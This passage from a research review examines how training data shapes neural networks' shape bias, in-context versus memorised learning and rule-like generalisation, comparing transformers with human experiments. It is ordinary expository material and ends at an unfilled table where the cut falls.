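All these shape-bias scores come from the cue-conflict images, and recent studies have found serious problems with these images. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) point out in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that the misleading texture covers the background as well as the object, so it takes up more of the picture than the shape does. The texture also includes colours and pieces of outline. The human participants answered by clicking on icons showing object outlines, which may have biased them towards shape.

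The problem with the background appears to be large. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) removed the texture from the background and kept it on the object. This raised ordinary networks' scores about as much as training on restyled pictures had raised scores on the original test.

Burgert and colleagues replaced the conflict between shape and texture with a test that suppresses one kind of information at a time and measures how much accuracy remains. They reduced texture by smoothing the pictures, and disrupted shape by cutting the pictures into squares and shuffling them. Shuffling a 3-by-3 grid mainly disrupts an object's overall shape, while shuffling a 6-by-6 grid also breaks up its parts.

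| Change to the picture | Accuracy kept by people | Accuracy kept by ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothed texture | 98% | 80% |
| Shuffled, 3 by 3 | 97% | 83% |
| Shuffled, 6 by 6 | 76% | 28% |

They conclude that the network relies mainly on local shape, such as the contours of small parts. A modern training procedure raised the last figure from 28% to 62% in the same architecture, so this reliance isn't fixed either.

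Burgert and colleagues' comparison of shape and texture was uneven. By their own measurements, smoothing left about half of the texture in a picture, while shuffling on the finer grid left less than a fifth of the shape. Smoothing also reduced ResNet-50's accuracy about ten times as much as it reduced people's. The results show that the network uses local shape heavily, but it still seems to depend on texture more than people do.

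The same team trained ResNet-50 from scratch on other kinds of images. The network relied more on colour when trained on medical images and more on texture when trained on satellite and aerial images, perhaps because fields and residential areas look like repeating patterns from above. These results support the experience view whether or not ImageNet produces a texture bias.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that many cue-conflict images are barely recognisable. When networks could choose any ImageNet label, they identified the shape in only 4% of the images and the texture in 21%. The paper also criticises the score for being a ratio, because a network that identifies shape 8% of the time and texture 2% of the time gets the same score as one with rates of 80% and 20%. This is a fair objection to comparing networks by the ratio alone,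 but it doesn't undermine the main result on altered training pictures. Hermann and colleagues' final network did become better at using shape, giving the shape answer for 38.3% of all the images, up from 11.7%.

Kim and colleagues built a new test from categories that people and networks easily recognise by shape alone or texture alone. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference, ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49 on this test, compared with 0.77 on the old one. The new test measures how well a network can use each cue on its own, which doesn't necessarily predict what it does when the cues conflict. Training methods that encourage the use of shape, including training on restyled pictures, still shifted the preference towards shape. These results cast doubt on the size of the original texture bias, but not on the influence of the training pictures.

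### Training on a developing infant's view

Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, used training pictures closer to what a child sees than restyled paintings are. Newborns have blurred vision, little sensitivity to contrast and almost no colour vision. Lu and colleagues collected measurements of how all three improve from birth to age 25, and filtered the training pictures to match that development. In the main version, each pass through the data represented two months of life.

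For acuity, they blurred each picture by an amount

σ = 4 · (20/600) · w / (100x)

where σ is the width of the blur in pixels, w is the width of the picture and x is the acuity. Someone with 20/600 vision has to be 20 feet from something that a person with normal vision can make out at 600 feet. A picture 100 pixels wide gets a blur of 4 pixels at that acuity, and 0.4 pixels at 20/60. For colour, they mixed the picture with a grey copy and gradually reduced the share of grey. For contrast, they split the picture into waves of different fineness and deleted the waves whose strength fell below a threshold, which they lowered with age.

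On a dataset of 1.5 million photographs, a ResNet-50 with ordinary training had a shape bias of 0.34 on the cue-conflict test. Three versions of the schedule scored 0.70, 0.83 and 0.90, compared with about 0.88 for children aged four to six and 0.96 for adults. The version that scored 0.70 also recognised ordinary photographs slightly better than the standard network (65.0% compared with 63.0%), while the one that scored 0.83 was 4.3 points less accurate. Lu and colleagues had picked these versions from a search over many settings on a smaller dataset, partly for their shape bias, which makes the match with human scores less impressive. But the settings also worked on ImageNet without further tuning, and the middle version raised the shape bias in all eight other architectures they tried.

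To find out which ability mattered most, Lu and colleagues trained networks with every combination of the three. Contrast alone gave a shape bias of 0.73, blur alone 0.41, blur and colour together 0.44, and all three together 0.85. The importance of contrast was unexpected because earlier work had concentrated on blur. For example, *Early experience with low-pass filtered images facilitates visual category learning* found that blurred pictures early in training helped a network learn everyday categories. Lu and colleagues explain that strong waves mostly carry an object's overall structure and weak ones mostly carry texture. Blur removes fine detail but leaves weak, coarse patterns in place.

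The ranking may partly reflect how strongly they applied each filter. They calculated the blur from measured acuity, but tuned the initial contrast threshold as a training setting, and they describe the contrast filter as only an approximation of infants' thresholds. They also trained only one network for each combination, although the gap between 0.73 and 0.41 is probably too large to be chance.

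The order of the pictures mattered too. When Lu and colleagues kept the same mixture of filters but shuffled the ages, the network's shape bias was clearly lower than with the natural order. The early training must have left a preference for shape that later, sharper pictures did not remove.

Because the cue-conflict test is open to doubt, their results on other tests matter. One test used abstract shapes hidden in the layout of natural scenes. The network trained on the schedule that produced the strongest shape bias identified 36.2% of these shapes, compared with 8.7% for a standard ResNet-50 and 14.3% for one trained on restyled pictures. So restyling can produce a high cue-conflict score without much ability to recognise an overall shape. Under severe noise, blur or simulated bad weather, the network trained on the main version of the schedule was about twice as accurate as the standard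 network. It was also more accurate against one kind of adversarial attack, in which a picture is changed slightly to cause errors, scoring 39% compared with the standard network's 11%. Its resistance to blur is unsurprising because it trained on blurred pictures, but it had no training on snow or adversarial attacks.

### Children who gained sight late

If poor early vision teaches people to use overall shape, then people who miss that period should have trouble using it. Some children are born with dense cataracts and have surgery only years later. According to *Potential role of developmental experience in the emergence of the parvo-magno distinction*, much of their visual system has matured by then despite their blindness. Their colour sensitivity is normal within days of surgery and their acuity is better than a newborn's, so they miss the period of poor vision. As the hypothesis predicts,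 they later have difficulty with tasks that require combining information from across the visual field, such as recognising faces, judging how the parts of a face are arranged and perceiving large-scale motion.

Early blindness may also cause the same difficulties by damaging the developing visual system. Each extra week of deprivation in the first three or four months permanently reduces acuity, according to *An electrophysiological biomarker for the classification of cataract-reversal patients*. Children whose cataracts develop later in childhood do much better, which fits both explanations because they had the normal blurred start and also escaped early blindness.

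Late-treated children also probably do not go straight from no sight to clear sight. *Recalibrating vision-for-action requires years after sight restoration from congenital cataracts* describes 20 Ethiopian patients aged 8 to 20, whose acuity averaged 1.37 cycles per degree before surgery and 5.04 afterwards. A cycle is one dark and one light stripe. Lu and colleagues equate 20/600 vision with 1 cycle per degree and normal vision with 30, so on average these patients had very blurred sight before surgery and about a sixth of normal acuity after it. Their experience differs from normal development in both the amount and the timing of the blur, and none of these findings directly compares shape with texture. The findings are consistent with the network results but add only modest support.

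### A property of the eye or of the input

In Lu and colleagues' networks, the filters count as data because the experimenters changed the pictures and left the architecture alone. The classification is less clear for a child. A nursery looks blurred to a newborn because the newborn's visual system is immature, so the blur belongs to the learner if the learner is the whole child. If the learner is only the visual cortex, an immature retina changes its input, and that blur belongs to the data. But some limits on infant vision lie in the cortex itself and belong to the learner on either definition. Lu and colleagues used behavioural measurements that combine retinal and cortical limits, and did not try to separate them.

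No experiment on networks could settle whether blur that occurs before any learning belongs to the data or to the network, because blurring the pictures and adding a fixed blurring layer at the front of the network are the same calculation and lead to the same trained weights. Random crops can similarly be described either as part of the training procedure or as a change to the data distribution.

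An infant's vision matures on a largely built-in timetable, which continues even in children who can't see. This gives the learner view some support, but the filters contain no information about which categories exist or what shape anything is. The network still has to learn that from the pictures, and the filters affect which features it can use. The toddler experiments are easier to interpret because the groups differed only in the objects and names they met, not in their eyes or stage of development. They show that experience can produce a shape bias in naming, but not whether blurred early vision had already made shape easier for those children to learn.

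## When learners memorise and when they infer from context

A learner that meets a familiar item alongside helpful examples can answer from memory or work the answer out from the examples. Which of these a transformer does depends heavily on how often items recur in its training data and whether they recur close together. People trained on a similar task respond to repetition in much the same way, although adults can already infer from context when they start, while a network has to learn how.

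### Labels for handwritten characters

Chan and colleagues trained transformers on Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. Every training sequence had eight images, each followed by its label, and then a query image whose label the network had to predict. Each character kept the same label throughout training.

In some sequences, called bursty, the query's character appeared three times among the eight pairs, so the network could find the label in the context. A second character also appeared three times, so the network could not succeed by simply giving the most common label. In the remaining sequences, the experimenters drew every image at random. With 1,600 characters, a random context includes the query's character only about once in 200 sequences, so the network has to remember the label.

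Chan and colleagues tested the two abilities separately. The in-context test used two characters that the network had never seen, with four images of each, and assigned them the labels 0 and 1 afresh in every sequence, so the network could find the right label only from the context. They compared only the network's outputs for 0 and 1, so guessing would score 50%. The in-weights test used familiar characters with their usual labels but left the query's character out of the context. Guessing would be right about once in 1,600 attempts.

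The larger the share of bursty sequences in training, the better the networks learned in context and the worse they remembered labels. Increasing the number of characters had a similar effect. Chan and colleagues kept 90% of the sequences bursty and raised the number of characters from 100 to 1,600, so that each served as the query a sixteenth as often. In-context learning improved and in-weights learning declined. Networks with 1,600 characters remembered less even after the same number of exposures per character, so having fewer chances to learn each label doesn't fully explain the decline.

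Rotating and flipping the images produced 12,800 classes and pushed the networks further towards in-context learning. Some characters look the same after a rotation or a flip, so this also gave some identical images several labels. Chan and colleagues tested the effect of multiple labels separately by assigning several to each character and choosing one at random for each sequence. The character kept that label throughout the sequence, much as "bank" usually keeps one meaning within a conversation. Having more labels per character also strengthened in-context learning, presumably because the networks could no longer rely on a remembered label.

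More surprisingly, in-context learning also tended to grow stronger as the images of each character varied more, and was weaker when every instance of a character was the same image. The variation made it harder to match a new image to an earlier one in the context, but it interfered even more with remembering labels.

In all these networks, gaining one ability meant losing the other. To get both, Chan and colleagues drew the 12,800 classes from a Zipf distribution instead of making them equally common. With no skew, the networks learned only in context. With strong skew, they remembered the ten most common classes and lost the ability to learn in context. At a Zipf exponent (α) of 1, they did well on both tests. The ten most common classes then make up about 29% of the data, while each of the others averages about one example in 18,000, so the data contain some labels worth remembering among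 many that are not. The networks did not remember the rarer classes at any exponent.

Chan and colleagues also trained LSTMs and a simpler type of recurrent network on the same data. They tried versions with 2 and 12 layers, using 15 training settings for each, and none scored above chance on the in-context test. The transformers remembered labels at least as well as the recurrent networks did, so the recurrent networks had not simply become better at memorising instead. The data still played a large role, because the same transformer learned in context after training on some datasets but not others.

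### Induction heads

Transformers can learn in context because of attention. Each position in a sequence gives a score to every position up to and including itself, and collects information from them in proportion to the weights

weight of position j = e^(s_j) / Σ e^(s_k)

where s_j is the score of position j and the sum runs over all the available positions. If one of 15 positions scores 5 and the rest score 0, it gets a weight of 91%, so attention can amount to looking something up. One such operation, with its own way of scoring, is an attention head.

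Earlier research on language models identified a circuit of two attention heads, in successive layers, that copies an answer from the context. The second is called the induction head. For example, if the context contains a cat followed by the label 5, among other pairs, and the query is another cat, the circuit copies the label 5 as the answer.

1. In the first layer, the position holding each label attends to the image it belongs to and adds information about that image to its own representation. The position with the 5 now also carries the information that the 5 goes with a cat.
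2. In the second layer, the query looks for a position carrying information about a cat that goes with a label, and finds the one with the 5.
3. The query's position copies the 5, and the network outputs it.

This method needs more than one layer. With a single layer, the query could find the earlier cat, but that position would contain only the cat, not its label. The circuit does not depend on which image it is given, so it also works for images that never appeared in training.

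In *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026) found this circuit in a transformer with two layers and one head per layer. In their task, the correct label came three positions after the matching item. The first head linked items and labels three positions apart, and the second focused the query's attention on the correct label.

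The circuit helps to explain the effect of burstiness, because copying reduces the training error only if the answer is in the context. It also suggests why recurrent networks struggle, since an LSTM has to carry all the pairs forward in a fixed-size state before the query shows which one is needed. But this can't be the full explanation, because Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield also gave an LSTM the query first, and it still didn't reliably learn in context. They add that other researchers have got recurrent and even plain feed-forward networks to learn in context under particular conditions. The architecture therefore seems to affect how easily in-context learning develops, rather than whether it is possible.

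### Why in-context learning can fade

Chan and colleagues noticed that some networks favoured in-context learning early in training but later relied more on memory. Singh and colleagues studied this decay, known as transience. Raventós and colleagues found that transformers could solve new regression problems only if the number of different problems they were trained on passed a threshold. Transformers trained on fewer could handle only the problems they had trained on.

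*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) explains both findings as a trade-off between how well a strategy fits the data and how complex it is. In one of the paper's three settings, the training data come from a fixed set of urns, each with its own mixture of coloured balls. Each sequence is drawn from one urn, and the network has to predict the next ball. The memorising strategy is to work out which of the training urns the balls probably came from. The generalising strategy is to use the proportions of colours drawn so far, after adding one imaginary ball of each colour.

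For example, suppose two training urns hold 10% and 60% red balls, and a new urn produces ten red balls in a row. The generalising strategy gives an 11/12 (92%) chance that the next ball is red. Under the memorising strategy, the new urn is almost certainly the 60% one, so the chance is 60%. The memorising strategy is more accurate on average on the training urns, because it only has to distinguish between two possibilities. Both strategies use the context here, but in a second setting, which resembles the character task, memorising corresponds to in-weights learning and generalising to in-context learning.

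Wurgaft and colleagues treat training as a Bayesian comparison of the two strategies. The log of the odds in favour of memorising is

η = γ · N^(1−a) · ΔL − C

where N is the number of training steps and ΔL is the amount by which memorising lowers the average error on the training tasks. C measures how much more complex the memorising strategy is, and the constants γ and a describe how quickly evidence builds up. The network's prediction is a weighted average of the two strategies' predictions, with a weight of 1/(1 + e^(−η)) on memorising.

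Early in training N is small, so C dominates and the simpler, generalising strategy wins. The evidence for memorising then accumulates until it outweighs C, which produces transience. The two strategies have equal weight at

N* = (C / (γ · ΔL))^(1/(1−a))

More training tasks make the memorising strategy more complex, because it needs a longer list, and also reduce its advantage in accuracy. If a is 0.5, doubling C and halving ΔL makes N* sixteen times as large. With enough tasks, the switch may come too late for any practical training run to reach, which would look like a diversity threshold.

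The formula's three adjustable constants are γ, a and one inside C that sets how strongly complexity counts. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted them to part of the results and could then predict the rest closely. In the regression setting, the formula explained an average of 97% of the variance in the transformers' outputs. It also correctly predicted that the time before the switch would grow faster than the number of tasks, but the last two switches they observed did not occur at the predicted times.

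The fit is impressive, but it comes from settings where two strategies account for almost everything the network does. Wurgaft and colleagues also estimated each strategy's complexity indirectly, from the size of a compressed file containing its code and data. They acknowledge that this may differ from how hard the strategy is for a transformer to implement.

On this account, the training tasks determine how much a learner gains from memorising, and the learner's bias towards simplicity determines how long it delays doing so. Widening the network's layers made memorising more likely and reduced the fitted penalty for complexity. Networks that differ only in size can therefore learn different strategies from the same training data.

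### People on a similar task

Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield adapted the character task for people. Across their experiments they tested 530 people, most of them online. On each trial, a participant saw a ring of seven pictures alternating with seven digits, and a query picture in the middle. During training, the ring always contained a copy of the query, and the correct digit was three steps clockwise from it. Participants didn't know this rule at the start. They pressed a digit, saw the right answer, and could either discover the "+3 steps" rule or memorise which digit went with which picture.

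Four groups of 30 people each had 150 training trials. The query pictures were drawn from Zipf distributions with a different exponent for each group: 0, 1, 2 or 4. At an exponent of 0, every query picture appeared once. At an exponent of 4, one picture was the query in 139 trials, another in nine and a third in two.

By the end of training, the groups were about equally accurate, averaging 85.6%. Two tests without feedback then measured each strategy separately. The in-context test used new pictures, so it could be answered only by using the rule. The in-weights test used a picture from training but left it out of the ring, so it could be answered only from memory. Guessing would score 10% on either test.

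| Training data | People, in context | People, from memory | Transformers, in context | Transformers, from memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every picture equally common (α = 0) | 85.7% | 7.3% | about 100% | about 10% |
| Strong skew (α = 4) | 17.0% | 97.4% | about 10% | about 100% |

Both kinds of learner switched strategies at an exponent of around 1. In another test, a familiar picture appeared in the ring with a different digit than in training. People trained on varied pictures mostly followed the ring, while people trained on skewed data increasingly followed their memory. A second sample of 120 people, with predictions registered in advance, showed the same effects.

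The extreme groups' percentages are less informative about memory than they seem. The memory test drew its pictures from the same distribution as the training, so with strong skew, over 90% of its questions were about one picture, and a participant could score well by remembering a single digit. The people who saw 150 pictures once each had little chance of remembering any of them. The striking result is that most people who could succeed by remembering one digit did not discover a rule that was available on every trial.

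The similar results may also have different causes. The transformers started with random weights and had to develop a circuit for inferring from context. The human participants were adults who could already search a display and try out rules, so their training only affected whether they had a reason to do so. Both results suggest that the distribution of experience strongly affects which strategy a learner uses, but only the transformer results concern where the ability to infer from context comes from.

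Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield studied how people applied the rule by blurring the display for another 40 participants, who could move a small clear window over it with a mouse. On the in-context test, people trained on varied pictures first looked for the copy of the query and then moved to the digit three steps away. They looked at the copy in 84.5% of trials and at the correct digit in 82.8%, compared with 43.0% and 32.6% for people trained with an exponent of 2.

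Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield compare these two mouse movements to the two attention heads, since both involve searching for a match and linking it to a label. The movements are good evidence that people used the rule, but much weaker evidence that they used anything like an induction head, because anyone who applies the rule has to find the picture before the digit. The transformer also links every item in the context to its label at once, whereas people link only the one they need. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield warn against concluding that people and transformers share an algorithm.

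### Whether one learner can do both

In the first experiment, only 5 of 127 people did well on both the memorisation test and the in-context test. About 7% of the transformers scored above chance on both, but their in-context performance was poor because they had only learned to pick a digit from the context at random.

Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield then mixed two distributions, drawing half the query pictures from a uniform distribution and half from a Zipf distribution with an exponent of 2, in random order. People averaged 65.6% on the in-context test and 57.4% on the memory test. Two groups of people, each good at only one test, could produce averages like these, so the researchers also looked at individuals. Of the 50 people, 17 did well on both tests, as did about 31 of 50 transformers.

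This seems to conflict with Chan and colleagues' finding that a plain Zipf distribution with an exponent of 1 is enough. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield argue that the earlier result holds for groups of networks but not for individual ones. In their experiments at this exponent, some transformers learned in context, others memorised, and about half failed to learn the training task at all. Transformers with up to ten layers did not acquire both strategies either. Chan and colleagues reported averages over three networks per condition, so combining networks that had each learned only one strategy could have affected their scores.

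The scoring also differed. Chan and colleagues' main test compared only the two labels in the context. When they counted every label the network could produce, in-context scores at an exponent of 1 fell but stayed above chance. The networks often gave a label that wasn't in the context, but chose well when restricted to the two that were. Chan and colleagues conclude that a network can be able both to memorise labels and to infer them from context, without reliably using the right ability. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield counted all ten digits, so such a network could look like a poor in-context learner on their test.

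Scoring and averaging probably explain part of the disagreement, but the tasks also differ in other ways, and the best exponent seems to vary. Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, trained transformers on 100 rankings of the same items, whose frequencies followed a Zipf distribution. Individual networks did well on both familiar and new rankings when the exponent was between 2 and 4. At 4, the most common ranking makes up 92% of the training data. But 90% of the training examples included worked reasoning steps, so the networks didn't have to discover how to infer a ranking from the context, and a small share of varied examples may be enough with that help.

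According to all three studies, a learner needs both repeated and varied material to acquire both strategies. The studies differ on whether a single Zipf curve provides the right mixture, and the answer appears to depend on the task and the training procedure. Chan and colleagues expected the best exponent to vary with these factors, so the match between their result and the exponent for word frequencies may be a coincidence.

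A mixture also helps much larger networks that can already learn in context. In *Contrast Matters*, Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models with one to eight billion parameters on tasks such as translation, placing a few solved examples before each training item. When the examples were chosen at random, the models gradually stopped using the context, and even a nearly identical solved example barely improved their translations. When the examples were always similar to the item, the models learned less of the task in their weights and did worse on items without a close match. With a mix of related and unrelated examples, the models could still use the context and also perform the task from their weights. This fits the results on burstiness, because a model learns to use the context only if the context is sometimes useful during training.

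### Training order and competition between strategies

Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield next kept the mixture of trials the same and changed the order. One group of 50 people had two blocks of varied pictures followed by two blocks of skewed ones, and another group had them in the reverse order. As the researchers had predicted, people who started with varied pictures did better on the in-context test, and the two groups remembered pictures equally well. People who started by memorising often failed to discover the rule, while those who discovered it first could still memorise.

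Transformers did badly with either order. Those that started with varied data learned in context and then lost that ability as they memorised, while those that started with skewed data did the opposite. This is catastrophic interference, in which new learning overwrites old learning in the same weights. Almost none of these transformers ended up with both strategies, whereas most transformers that saw the same kinds of examples in random order did.

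The benefit to people is less certain than the damage to transformers. The evidence for it comes from comparing people who had varied training first with people who had skewed training first. Two further groups alternated between varied and skewed blocks, and neither differed significantly from the others, so the experiment doesn't show that starting with variety is better than mixing. On a combined measure of both abilities, the evidence was about equally balanced for and against a difference between the two main groups. The transformers also had far more training than people did, with 640,000 sequences in a standard run compared with 120 trials, so later training had far more opportunity to overwrite earlier learning.

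Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025), in *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks*, suggest that successful in-context learning may suppress in-weights learning. If a network can already get the right answer from the context, it makes few errors, so its weights hardly change. They cite similar findings in people, who learn some things quickly using working memory but retain them less well.

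This proposal fits only some of Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield's results. It explains why people who could answer from memory had little reason to look for a rule. But it also suggests that people who found the rule first should have remembered fewer of the later pictures, and they did not. Perhaps recalling a familiar digit was quicker than searching the ring, or too few people had found the rule for the study to detect any drop in memory.

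Russin and colleagues (2025) used the proposal to explain why the best order of examples depends on the task. In an earlier study, people learning categories defined by one feature, such as the length of a line, did better when the examples of each category were grouped together. When the categories depended on two features jointly, people did better when examples from different categories were mixed. Both advantages were moderate, at about half and a third of a standard deviation respectively.

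An untrained transformer, which could learn only by changing its weights, did better with mixed examples in both tasks, because when examples were grouped, learning the second category overwrote the first. Russin and colleagues then gave transformers practice on many one-feature tasks so that they could learn new ones in context. These networks reproduced both human patterns. With a simple rule, they learned in context and did better with grouped examples. Without one, in-context learning failed, the errors changed the weights, and mixed examples worked better. However, Russin and colleagues had deliberately grouped the examples in all the practice tasks so that in-context learning would work better with grouped examples. The experiment therefore shows that one network can display both patterns, but it doesn't explain why people do better with grouped examples when there is a simple rule.

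### Remembered rankings and step-by-step reasoning

Inferring from context can require more than copying a label. Most people know immediately that a horse is heavier than a rabbit. Russin and colleagues (2026) call this geometric inference, because the learner compares positions in a stored ordering. If people learn that Ann is taller than Bea, Cal is taller than Dee and Bea is taller than Cal, they need a moment to work out that Ann is taller than Dee. Russin and colleagues call this algebraic inference, because the learner applies a rule to one relation after another.

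Distance in the ranking should affect the two methods in opposite ways. Stored positions are imprecise, so items far apart are easier to compare than neighbours. If each position has random error with a standard deviation of one rank, a learner will correctly order neighbours about 76% of the time and items two ranks apart about 92% of the time. Reasoning step by step gets harder with distance, because each link is another chance to make a mistake. If each link succeeds 95% of the time, a chain of six succeeds only 74% of the time.

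Russin and colleagues trained 40 people on a single ranking of seven pictures, showing them only neighbouring pairs. When tested on these pictures without useful context, people were more accurate on pairs that were further apart in the ranking. When shown new pictures together with the relations needed to rank them, they were less accurate and slower on pairs that were further apart. Small transformers trained on step-by-step reasoning showed both accuracy patterns. So did 15 of 18 large language models, which were tested on familiar rankings, such as countries by population, and on new rankings based on invented facts about people's heights.

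The two methods can also conflict. The researchers gave language models statements that reversed a familiar ranking and told them to use only those statements. When the models had to answer immediately, they were usually less accurate than with statements that matched the facts. More reasoning improved accuracy on the reversed rankings in 98 of 110 combinations of model and subject. People had similar trouble with statements that gave animals' weights in a scrambled order. They were less accurate than with true statements, and their accuracy fell with distance instead of rising.

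Interventions inside the networks provide stronger evidence that the methods are separate. In Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Russin and colleagues found and erased the direction in the network's activity that encoded an item's familiar rank. This made the model worse at answering from memory, but not at answering after reasoning. Disabling 32 of its 4,096 attention heads, chosen because they attended to the relevant statements during reasoning, made it worse at answering after reasoning, but not from memory. Interventions in the small transformers gave similar results.

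Separate mechanisms can still compete during learning. The drug midazolam temporarily impairs explicit memory, and in an earlier experiment, people who took it before learning a ranking did better on pairs they had not studied. To imitate the drug's effect, Russin and colleagues disabled the context-reading heads of small transformers while the networks learned a ranking. The networks then remembered more about pairs that were not neighbours, but became worse at inferring new rankings from context. This supports the proposal that succeeding by using context suppresses learning in the weights. The evidence from people is much weaker, because the drug experiment had only 11 participants in each group.

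## Whether rule-like behaviour can come from data alone

A learner that works out the ranking of unfamiliar people from a few statements is applying a rule to new cases. Psychologists and linguists have long disputed whether a learner can acquire rules from examples or needs built-in mechanisms for them. Recent experiments show that varied training data can lead a general-purpose network to follow a rule, but only if the network is able to carry it out.

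### The English past tense

Most English verbs form the past tense with "-ed". Speakers pronounce this ending as in "patted" after a t or d, as in "sacked" after other voiceless consonants, and as in "sagged" after any other sound. In 1958 Berko showed that children and adults can supply the past tense of invented verbs, so they can't only be recalling forms they have heard. Children are commonly thought to say "came" at first, then "comed" for a while, and finally "came" again, which looks like the effect of learning a rule and applying it too widely.

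*On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (Rumelhart and McClelland, 1986) described a network that turned verb stems into past tenses without any explicit rule. It handled many regular and irregular verbs with a single layer of adjustable weights, and made some of the same errors as children. The network could only take inputs of a fixed size, so it represented each word as the set of three-sound sequences in it. "Cat", for example, became start-c-a, c-a-t and a-t-end, which the network broke down into features of the sounds.

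Steven Pinker and Alan Prince published a detailed rebuttal in 1988. They pointed out that "slit" and "silt" have no three-sound sequences in common, so this coding makes them look unrelated. In the Australian language Oykangand, "algal" (straight) and "algalgal" (ramrod straight) contain exactly the same sequences, so the network can't tell them apart. Pinker and Prince proposed that people instead use a general rule for regular verbs and memory for irregular ones. According to *Are we there yet?* (2019), their arguments led many linguists to dismiss neural networks altogether.

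Kirov and Cotterell (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, returned to the problem with a modern design in which one recurrent network reads the stem sound by sound and another produces the past tense. Such networks form the past tense of new verbs almost perfectly, without built-in information about sounds. Many of the original failures therefore came from how the 1986 network coded words, not from learning by example. Kirov and Cotterell deliberately left open whether their network "uses rules".

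In a reply to questions about their paper, Pinker and Prince said they were asking which theory is true of people, and had never claimed that such networks couldn't learn the past tense in principle. Seidenberg and Plaut (2012), looking back after 25 years, thought it unclear who had won the debate. Accuracy on new verbs can't show which theory is right, because a new regular verb usually resembles familiar ones, so a learner could get it right by rule or by similarity.

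### The partial-exposure test

Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2021), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, designed a test on which rule-based and exemplar-based learners behave differently. Suppose a learner sees a purple circle and a purple diamond, both called "fep", and a green diamond called "dax". It then has to name a green circle. Colour alone explains all three names, so a rule-based learner says "dax". An exemplar-based learner has no clear preference, because the green circle has the same colour as the dax and the same shape as one of the feps. If A and B stand for purple and green, and W and X for diamond and circle, the learner trains on AX, AW and BW and has to classify BX.

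In a comparison condition, the learner never sees the purple circle. Both kinds of learner should then say "dax", because the green diamond is the only object the learner has seen that shares a feature with the green circle. Adding the purple circle doesn't change the rule, so any resulting loss of accuracy indicates that the learner relies on similarity.

A short calculation shows why the extra example can do harm. Let the similarity of two objects be q if they differ in one feature and q² if they differ in both, where q is between 0 and 1. Code "dax" as +1 and "fep" as −1. Kernel regression, a standard similarity-based method, predicts new cases from a weighted sum of similarities that fits the training examples exactly. Without the purple circle, its output for the green circle is q. With the purple circle, the output is

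q·(+1) + q·(−1) − q²·(−1) = q²

where the terms come from the green diamond, the purple circle and the purple diamond in that order. If q is 0.2, the extra example reduces the output from 0.2 to 0.04, so weak a preference for "dax" that a little noise could reverse it. If q is 0.9, the output falls only from 0.9 to 0.81.

Dasgupta and colleagues found the same trend in a related method, where accuracy dropped most when similarity fell off quickly with distance. A linear classifier lost no accuracy, and small neural networks fell in between. Widening the networks made them more exemplar-based.

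The effect was large on real text. The researchers trained an LSTM to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, with the word "film" as the irrelevant feature, and tested it on reviews of one sentiment that contained the word. If no training review contained "film", the LSTM was right 84% of the time. If the word had appeared in training, but only in reviews of the opposite sentiment, accuracy fell to 30.1%, which is worse than guessing. This happened partly because the word was easier to learn than the sentiment.

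Image networks also did worse with partial exposure. In one case, leaving out every picture of a man who wasn't blond raised a small residual network's accuracy at recognising blond men's hair colour from about 50% to 68%. Variety in the training data therefore doesn't automatically favour rules. If a feature varies but some of its combinations with other features are missing, the data contain a new correlation that an exemplar-based learner will use.

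### Rules from weights and from context

In *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights* (2022), Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues gave transformers the same test in two ways. Each item had two features, both made of random numbers, so neither was easier to learn. In one version, the network learned the labels of AX, AW and BW during training, then gave BX the label that the rule predicts. This means it generalised by rule from what it had stored in its weights.

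In the other version, the network first practised learning from context. Each practice sequence showed three classes of item four times each, then another item from one of those classes. Either method would work on these sequences, so the practice favoured neither. When the researchers then placed AX, AW and BW in the context, the network gave BX the labels of AX and BW about equally often, as an exemplar-based learner would.

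The preference for exemplars in context depended on the training data. After training on sequences in which only the rule gave the right answer, the same kind of transformer followed the rule on new sequences. The architecture therefore allowed both kinds of generalisation.

The transformers generalised by rule from information stored in their weights, unlike the LSTMs and image networks in the earlier results. The transformers' training data had clearly separated features that were equally easy to learn, which may partly explain the difference. Neither kind of generalisation is common to all neural networks.

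Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues also tested language models from that period. They described objects by colour and shape, gave them nonsense words as labels, and measured how much more often a model relied on the predictive feature than it did when both features were equally predictive. A model with 70 billion parameters was partly rule-based, one with 7 billion was less so, and one with 1 billion was almost purely exemplar-based.

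They suggest that natural language encourages rules because it combines words in regular ways, and that only large models learn this structure. They did not retrain any language model on different text, so the explanation is plausible but untested. In their experiments with small transformers, adding layers, attention heads or classes of item did not make behaviour more rule-based. Size may therefore help only when the training data contain rules to learn.

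### Swapping a rule inside a network

Behaviour on new items is only indirect evidence of what a network has learned. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) looked for a representation of the rule itself. They trained networks from scratch on prompts of five tokens, the units of text that a language model reads. The first three tokens follow the pattern ABA or ABB, and the last two begin a new instance of the same pattern. The next word should be "cup" after "sun hat sun cup pen" and "pen" after "sun hat hat cup pen".

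The third token shows which pattern applies. Li and Webb therefore recorded the network's average activity at that position over many ABA prompts and over many ABB prompts that used the same tokens. They then altered the network's activity during a new ABA prompt, at the same position and in every layer:

new activity = old activity − ABA average + ABB average

The words in the prompt stayed the same. If the network represents the pattern separately from the words, this change should switch its answer from "cup" to "pen". The flip rate is the share of prompts for which the network gives exactly the answer the other pattern requires.

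| What the researchers varied | Least varied data | Flip rate | More varied data | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
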